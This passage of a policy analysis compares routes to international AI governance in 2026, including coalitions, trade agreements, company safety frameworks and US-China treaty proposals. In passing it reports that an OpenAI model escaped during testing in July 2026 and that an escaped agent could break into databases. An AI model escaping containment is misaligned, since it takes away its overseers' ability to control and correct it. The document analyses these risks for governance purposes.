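Beyond that, governments and developers make different commitments. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns without retaliation, and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry, and to install mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is the most valuable, because much of the danger in 2026 came from models that companies were still testing.

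Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could reasonably argue that it already complies. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious national authority is the American government, which did not sign and keeps its own testing voluntary.

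Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that China's government, Google and Meta are also absent, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. No Chinese developer is on the list. Even so, two leading American developers made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not asked for in this form, which is some evidence that middle powers can deal with firms directly.

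Only five states signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia and Singapore signed only the September text, while Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris one. Together the two lists cover 24 states, which would be a substantial coalition if they all accepted the same obligations.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

In early summer, Andy Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, according to Manthorpe. By September Burnham was prime minister and wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact.

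The compact would call for human ability to intervene in advanced AI systems, incident reporting by developers and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The British government's announcement lists beneficial use as a fourth principle. Burnham presented the idea to a parliamentary committee a day after the heads of the AI Security Institute wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter.

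Burnham's approach differs from the Finnish and Norwegian one. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain would try to bring both into the agreement from the start, and either could water it down. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

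Britain also intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order weakens Britain's bargaining position, although it reduces the risk that British law will clash with the international rules. A government that already required independent tests could offer other states a working model and tell developers that the requirement would stay whatever the G20 decided. If every middle power waits for the others, none will require these tests, even though that is the easiest step each can take alone.

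### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, which they call "AI bridge powers", to reduce their dependence by developing frontier models jointly. Pooling makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many countries share it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

The partners would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, much as the members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, share its costs. They would receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. A few large facilities would bring researchers together, while other data centres did part of the work. Member states would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to appointed managers, so that the need for consensus did not stall it.

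Middle powers would have to close a large gap in computing power. Using figures from October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. European governments could afford that together, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven very large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. But the projected training costs leave out salaries, and a leading developer may train several such models a year. Amodei predicted that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the $1.1 billion the paper projects for that year.

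Talent looks more promising, although the partnership would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for it. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from outside the United States and China or work outside them. These include people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, so the figure is a count of potential recruits.

A joint model could help with safety even if it never quite caught up. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to give members more weight in negotiations, which is plausible because governments with a decent model of their own can refuse an untested American one and still have AI. Governments could achieve the same thing more cheaply by adopting free open models, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that the United States and China may stop companies from releasing open models once these become dangerous enough.

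The partnership would still depend on advanced chips, mostly American ones, as Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes. The US government can cut off the supply of chips, just as it can cut off access to a model. Adding another frontier developer could also intensify the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push companies to compete on safety, but its funders might just as easily press it to cut corners.

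In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan suggest a smaller start. A few middle powers would spend 36 months building shared computing power, data, models and tests, beginning with pilots in areas such as biosecurity monitoring. This would cost far less and teach governments to run a joint project, but it would do little to replace a frontier model that the US government had switched off.

### Putting AI rules into trade agreements

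*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published by the Lowy Institute in September 2026, argues for putting AI rules in regional trade agreements. Trade partners already have treaties, officials who know one another and something to lose. The digital agreement between Singapore and Australia has binding provisions on data flows but treats AI only as an area for cooperation. The article proposes making AI rules binding too, then copying the structure into larger pacts such as the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain.

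If a CPTPP member then failed to require incident reports from AI companies, its partners could bring a dispute and, if they won, withdraw some of its trade benefits. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration has such a penalty. The United States has no vote on the pact's rules because it pulled out of the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017. China applied to join in 2021 and would have to accept the rules to become a member.

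But the penalty would fall on a member government, and the most capable models come from companies in other countries. To reach those companies, members would have to agree on what a developer must do before it sells to their citizens. Trade law can restrict such requirements. The CPTPP bars a member from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of letting another member's companies sell it, and negotiators would have to make sure that similar protections did not block safety tests.

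Southeast Asia offers an early trial of this approach. On 14 November 2026, the members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, signed a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which enters into force after 180 days, in mid-May 2027. It sets common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Members that are ready can start a project without waiting for the slowest, and others can join later. The Lowy Institute's *Pathfinding lets Singapore lead on economic security without dividing ASEAN* recommends the same method for economic integration more generally.

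The agreement took three years to negotiate, and its first projects will probably be digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* expects members to rely more on coordination and gradual implementation than on formal dispute settlement, so the agreement would have much less force than the Lowy article hopes. Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar in Singapore, finds that ASEAN's AI guides set only a voluntary minimum, while binding laws come from individual states such as Vietnam (Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, 2026).

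*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a Cambridge study of 327 policy documents, is more optimistic. It describes a "third path" through regional forums that represent 62% of the world's economy. But two of the four forums are the G20 and the Asia-Pacific group APEC, and the United States and China belong to both.

Regional rules are probably best suited to harms that occur within the region. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, because people used it to make deepfakes. A common rule would make such bans more effective, but Indonesia's ban does not change how SpaceX trains the next version.

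### The landmine treaty as a test

Middle powers have acted without the great powers before, on the 1997 landmine treaty. Consensus talks ended in May 1996 without a ban. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by asking them to return and sign a ban before the end of 1997.

Two procedural rules made that deadline possible. Governments had to endorse the goal of a total ban before they could participate fully in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997. There, they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and when the others refused, it stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. Membership later passed 160, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

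The treaty's effect on states that never joined matters most for AI, but it is harder to measure. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by the campaign that pushed for the ban, has in recent years found new use by only a handful of governments, among them Russia and Myanmar. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Open trade between states almost disappeared, though not only because of the treaty, since the United States had already stopped its own exports in 1992. Landmine Monitor's estimate of the mines held by non-members fell from about 160 million in 1999 to under 50 million. Much of that drop is a correction, since early estimates put China's stockpile at 110 million mines and China later said it had fewer than five million.

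The treaty probably stigmatized mines even among countries that had not joined, as long as they had little need of them. The stigma did not stop Russia from using mines in Ukraine, where it saw a need. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised never to use them.

Five countries have left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, followed by Finland and Poland, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using on a large scale. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control in September 2026, less than a year after leaving the best-known agreement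 of this kind.

### Why AI is a harder case

The landmine coalition achieved most of its results by changing what its own members did. Dozens of them had made, stored or laid mines, so they could reduce the danger by destroying their own. The 24 states behind the two AI texts do so little frontier training that the most capable models would not be delayed if all of them stopped. Mines also stay where soldiers lay them, so a country that clears its fields is safer whatever Russia does, whereas an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a database in Canberra.

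Anti-personnel mines were also a minor weapon for the great powers, which could replace them with others. The American and Chinese governments see frontier AI as central to their economies and armed forces, and would give up far more by limiting it. Frontier AI is also harder to stigmatize. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost legs, and deminers could dig up a mine and identify the factory that made it, but a training run leaves no such evidence for outsiders to find.

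In one respect, the AI coalition is in a stronger position than the landmine coalition was. All 24 states have citizens and companies that pay for American models, or could, whereas Canada bought nothing from Russia's mine factories. The Paris Declaration's signatories, unlike the landmine treaty's, also include manufacturers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Those firms have promised to disclose risks and to be able to shut their models down. If one of them breaks these promises, the nine governments can stop buying its models, provided they are willing to go without them for longer than they did in June.

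## The case for rules made by firms and expert bodies

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that listed the dangerous abilities it would look for in its models and the safeguards it would add if it found them. METR, a small American research group that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies, including Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the UAE, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most adopted theirs before any law required it.

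The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Writing a good test for that ability takes virologists and close access to the model, which foreign ministries usually don't have.

This gap in knowledge is the main argument for letting firms and expert bodies write the rules. Supporters also expect such rules to keep up with the technology. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, while governments have talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing on a text. A company can also apply one policy in every country where it works, without needing a treaty. Hassabis's proposed standards body would draw on the same expertise, but under American leadership.

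### Dean Ball's market for regulators

A company that writes its own rules also decides whether it has kept them. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, would have private regulators decide instead. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and often lack money. He cites the bureau that enforces American chip controls, whose computer systems are outdated. He also fears that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, such as law and medicine.

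Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators, each with technical skill and independence from the industry. If OpenAI picked one of them, the regulator would check the company against its published safety standards and audit it every year. In return, victims could not sue OpenAI when a customer misused its models, for example to defraud them. OpenAI would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate. A developer that preferred to remain open to lawsuits could stay out.

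If companies can choose their regulator, they may all choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a regulator that negligently ignored violations. Every company certified by that regulator would then lose its protection. If Google and Meta shared a lax regulator that lost its licence after Meta's model caused a disaster, Google would lose its protection too, so it has a reason to choose a stricter one from the start.

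Ball calls revoking a regulator's licence a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt for frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that one regulator could easily certify most of them. Revoking that regulator's licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate, as governments hesitate to close a very large bank. Having more regulators would reduce that problem, but each would then depend on one or two big clients.

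The liability protection that companies get for joining is also limited. It covers misuse by customers, but a company would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Ball expects private regulators to work across borders more easily than governments do, and hopes other countries will copy the system. Until they do, a Chinese developer with little to fear from American juries would gain little from the protection.

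### How a technical standard becomes binding

Most technical standards start as advice. Engineers from companies, universities and government laboratories draft a text in a committee, and a standards organisation puts it to a vote. At ISO, the largest of these organisations, each country's national standards body has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the countries active in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. No country has a veto, and compliance with the standard is voluntary.

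A standard becomes binding when someone with power over a company demands it. Most American states, for example, have written into law the National Electrical Code, which was developed by a private fire-safety association. A government can also refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet a standard, and an insurer can refuse to cover them. Trade rules put some pressure on governments to use international standards. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has required members to base their technical regulations on such standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that prefers its own rule may have to defend it.

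AI companies' safety policies have started to become law. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. What counts as a violation is still unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The EU's code of practice also asks for frameworks. METR's proposal thus became a legal duty in about two years, which is very fast for a safety rule. But the company still writes the framework, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

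### How accounting standards spread

International accounting standards began as private rules and later won the support of regulators. In 1973 accountants' associations from ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Mexico, set up a committee in London to write the standards. A standard needed three-quarters of the votes on the committee's board, and companies were free to ignore it. In 2000 the international association of securities regulators recommended that its members let foreign companies selling shares in their markets use the standards.

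In 2001, a new board of 14 members took over the setting of international accounting standards. Trustees picked the members for their expertise, ten of them came from English-speaking countries, and eight votes were enough to pass a standard. The EU had no vote on the board, but in 2002 it passed a law requiring some 7,000 listed companies to use the board's standards from 2005. Australia and South Africa switched the same year. Brazil followed in 2010 and South Korea in 2011, though neither had helped to found the committee that the board replaced. Today more than 140 jurisdictions require the standards.

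The United States still requires its own companies to use American accounting standards, although it has accepted foreign companies' accounts under the international standards since 2007. Large adopters also gained influence without votes. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments demanded a change to a rule on how banks report losses. The board made the change within days, without its usual public consultation.

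This is encouraging for private rule-making, but the European law came 29 years after the first committee, and the standards spread widely only after that law. Companies also benefited from complying, since investors lend more readily to a business whose accounts they can read. A safety test costs the developer money and mostly benefits other people, so AI standards will probably need more help from governments.

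### Slow committees

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, have had a joint AI committee since 2017, and both the American and the Chinese standards bodies vote on it. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. Auditors can certify organisations that meet it, and Anthropic has been certified. But the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a certificate doesn't show a buyer whether a particular model is safe to release.

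Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the pace of AI development would make it hard for any international body to keep its standards up to date. Europe's experience supports this warning. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI law by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Standards for general-purpose models will arrive in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Experts can write rules quickly inside one company, but they are not obviously faster than diplomats when they have to agree with experts from thirty countries.

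### How companies kept their Seoul promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, which made this one of the few AI safety agreements signed by both American and Chinese firms. Four more companies signed later.

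Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three from China. IBM and Samsung, two of the eight, had published documents on narrower or more general AI practices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence.

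Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and nine more companies wrote one afterwards. The commitments made there were probably part of the reason, although companies could also see regulation coming in Europe and California.

The companies promise rather little in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", and several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its standards together. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the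 best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more.

The scores measure what companies wrote, but what companies do under pressure matters more, and that record is worse. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Supporters praise company policies for being easy to revise, but this also lets a company remove a promise just before keeping it would hurt its business.

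The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI and chose reviewers who largely share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. That is a good reason to be cautious about its grades, the best of which was a C+. It is less of a reason to doubt that companies withdrew pledges, because they publish their policies and anyone can compare the versions.

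Some disputes concern whether a company followed its own policy. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI should have added safeguards against misaligned behaviour to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, because the company had rated the model's hacking ability as "High". OpenAI replied that its policy required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was correct.

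### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop good safety practice, support research and share information. Amazon and Meta joined later. Applicants must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of safety work, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum's income in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, which is very little for a body that might set industry rules.

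Some of the Forum's work is useful to regulators and academics as well as companies. A $12 million research fund that it now manages helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in work with viruses.

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn one another about security flaws, attempted thefts and dangerous new abilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that they had done so, and that the material exchanged included collections of jailbreaks. It does not name the companies involved or describe any incident, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also use the Forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. Each has a strong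 commercial reason to cooperate on this.

Forum members keep more of their promises than other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the Biden administration. The six Forum members averaged 74% and the other ten 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such pledges. But the Forum admits only companies with a safety record, and its members are among the richest in the industry, so they might well have scored higher than the others even if they had not joined.

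### Joint tests by government institutes

Some of the expertise is in government. Ten states and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The network that followed in November 2024 linked the EU with public bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

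Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. The second covered ten languages and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

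This is valuable groundwork because a rule that depends on a test score is useless if two laboratories get different scores. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The network has no power to demand access to an unreleased model or to delay its release, and its members have not agreed on a score that a model must reach.

### Hiroshima's growing membership

The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023, offers the best figures on how a voluntary scheme spreads. It has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and, since February 2025, a questionnaire on how they follow it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. By April 2025, 19 organisations had reported. By October 2026, 31 had answered the revised questionnaire, according to 春夏冬. Seven were Japanese both times, so all the growth came from outside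 Japan. The Friends Group, for governments that support the process, had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026.

Joining the Friends Group requires almost nothing of a government, which doesn't even have to make its companies report. Filing a report takes more effort and gives critics something to check. But companies describe their own practices, and a larger number of reports doesn't show that any of them tested a model more carefully or delayed a release. Participation is also patchy among the leading developers, where it matters most. Of the nine that the Future of Life Institute examined, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are from G7 countries, nor had the three Chinese companies.

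### Capture by the largest companies

Companies that help write the rules can write them to suit themselves. Google can easily afford an expensive test that could put a start-up out of business. In its reply to Axios, Mistral objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", but Mistral never published the framework it promised and so has its own reasons to resist scrutiny.

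Ball answers that public regulators are vulnerable too, because they rely on the companies for information. American policy in 2026 gives him some support. The Trump administration decided not to publish its framework for frontier models, and only a few companies attended the briefing on it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Ball suggests that private regulators could make staff sell their shares in AI companies, limit how many of their staff come from the industry, and keep recent industry employees off their boards.

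Those safeguards are sensible, but today's private bodies lack them. All six directors of the Frontier Model Forum work for its member companies. Ball praises the Forum as a neutral channel for sensitive information, but it could hardly meet his requirement that a licensed regulator be independent of the industry.

### Antitrust law

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay a product can look like one. Employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' worries about antitrust for the lack of cooperation, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. The lawyers have had little guidance since December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American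 Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Two months later, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief was still warning AI companies about unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

The legal risk companies run by pausing work on AI models depends on what they agree to. An article in Lawfare discusses a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. There is little legal danger if each company decides for itself to stop, because the law is aimed at agreements. A binding promise to stop together is legally riskier but harder to abandon.

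Congress could change this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to permit safety cooperation while keeping the main principles of competition law. Another Lawfare article describes the option of copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. A U.S. Senate bill from July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), contains an antitrust exemption. Its definitions deal with stolen model weights, copied models and malicious code, so the exemption looks better suited to sharing warnings than to agreeing on a pause.

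### Leaving without a penalty

A company that abandons a voluntary commitment usually faces nothing worse than bad publicity. Under Ball's system, a developer that left would also lose its protection from lawsuits. That might keep companies in the system during ordinary times. It would be a weak deterrent if a company thought a six-month delay would make it lose the lead in AI, because the lost business could be worth far more than the legal protection.

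Many people inside the companies seem to agree that voluntary restraint won't be enough. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI if necessary. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. The companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every developer to the same rules at the same time.

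## The case for agreement that includes China or all states

The same rules can bind every frontier developer at the same time only if they cover DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI and Google. A coalition of democracies can't bind the Chinese companies, and middle powers have even less influence over them than over the American ones.

Some people who object to small coalitions on these grounds want, above all, a deal between the United States and China, because leaving out either country would leave some of the leading developers unrestricted. Others, the universalists, think rules will hold only if nearly every state helps to write them. If Washington and Beijing privately agreed on a limit for training runs and then invited everyone else to sign, the first group would welcome the deal, but many universalists would see two powerful countries dictating to the other 191 states.

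### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues roughly estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are guesses, but Hassabis also put the leading Chinese models only months behind in January 2026. A US-led coalition that halted its own developers would therefore have about half a year before China caught up, unless its chip controls slowed China much more than they have so far.

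Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards it until developers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. It has three main rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
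- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- States ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision. A secret frontier project would therefore need a large hidden cluster or many small ones, and intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing either.

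The limit is so strict that even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the computation it allows. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose secrets. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

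Under the proposal, the United States and China are expected to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, where necessary, by imposing sanctions. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other states with real influence over AI development might get seats later, but most of the world would have to obey the rules without a vote on them.

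### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty, which would also have to include the United States and China. It would allow large training runs under supervision. If OpenAI started one, government testers would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If the testers were not convinced the risk was acceptable, the American government would have to make OpenAI pause. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and inspectors could look for undeclared projects.

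Scholefield and colleagues would let the testing institutes set the threshold. The earlier proposals reviewed in their paper put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some of those proposals would also let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else could, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a ban, but it depends heavily on the testers. The international network of government institutes that would oversee the audits has no Chinese member. The most revealing tests also require security clearance, so an institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on OpenAI, and the United States a Chinese institute's verdict on DeepSeek. Britain's institute has warned that current tests can't certify a model as safe. Rivals would have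 much to dispute in an ambiguous result, whereas inspectors could at least measure computation against a limit.

### Why universalists want nearly every state

Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons. Ryan replies that the nuclear age produced alliances of friends but also institutions that included rivals, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectorate. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. Under this proposal, the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in writing the standards. A body with broader membership than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

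The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the US–China camp at least as well as it supports Ryan. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won additions, including a promise of disarmament and help with civilian nuclear power. China and France stayed out until 1992. The treaty became nearly universal, but the two rivals wrote most of it, and much of the resentment it causes comes from their broken promise of disarmament.

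Ryan raises the Biological Weapons Convention as a difficulty, because the United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001 after a decade of negotiations. Ryan responds that work on verification should begin early. But the convention is a worse precedent than this suggests, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wide membership did not prevent this, since nobody had the right to inspect.

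How many states an agreement needs depends on what it is meant to control. A limit on training has to cover the countries with enough compute, which for now are mainly the United States and China. But a model that anyone can download can be misused in any country. If someone in Nairobi used such a model to attack banks, the Kenyan police might be the only people able to make an arrest. Ryan also argues that developing countries are among the most exposed, because they have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds. The case for including all states is therefore much stronger for released models than for training.

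The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two research and advocacy groups launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable bans by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The bans could cover letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission or that people can't immediately shut down.

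The organisers don't endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That helps explain the broad support, but it postpones the hardest part. Almost everyone agrees that people should be able to switch an AI system off, but it is much harder to agree on the test a developer must pass to prove that they can.

The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI, several leading Chinese researchers and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, so the idea has support in both the United States and China. Signing requires little, though, and Z.ai missed a deadline for a safety framework that it had agreed to in Seoul. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the kind of agreement the campaign wants.

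### Leicht's doubts about both routes

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the talks of 2026, Leicht thinks that neither a great-power treaty nor a universal one is likely before advanced AI causes serious trouble. Like Chatham House, Leicht thinks Washington doesn't need a treaty to regulate its own companies. Washington has no AI regulation that it wants other countries to copy, and what it does want from them, such as military bases or factories, has little to do with AI rules.

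Leicht thinks inspections would force both powers to reveal secrets and might also expose China's smuggled chips, but doesn't claim to know China's internal motives. Leicht expects other governments to avoid any process that China leads because they fear losing access to American chips and models.

Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for and what is dangerous about it, so a compromise can be out of date before anyone signs it. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products, but it nearly failed when AI became a major political issue during the negotiations and ministers reopened what their officials had settled.

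Leicht therefore expects narrow deals in response to crises and advises researchers to have short, simple proposals ready. The model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Chinese and Russian support. It worked for a while, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

Washington needs Beijing's cooperation because an American law can't stop a criminal from using a powerful Chinese model. Former American officials also see talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). These are good reasons for the two governments to talk and share warnings, but not for either to accept foreign inspectors.

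### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI talks lapsed after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

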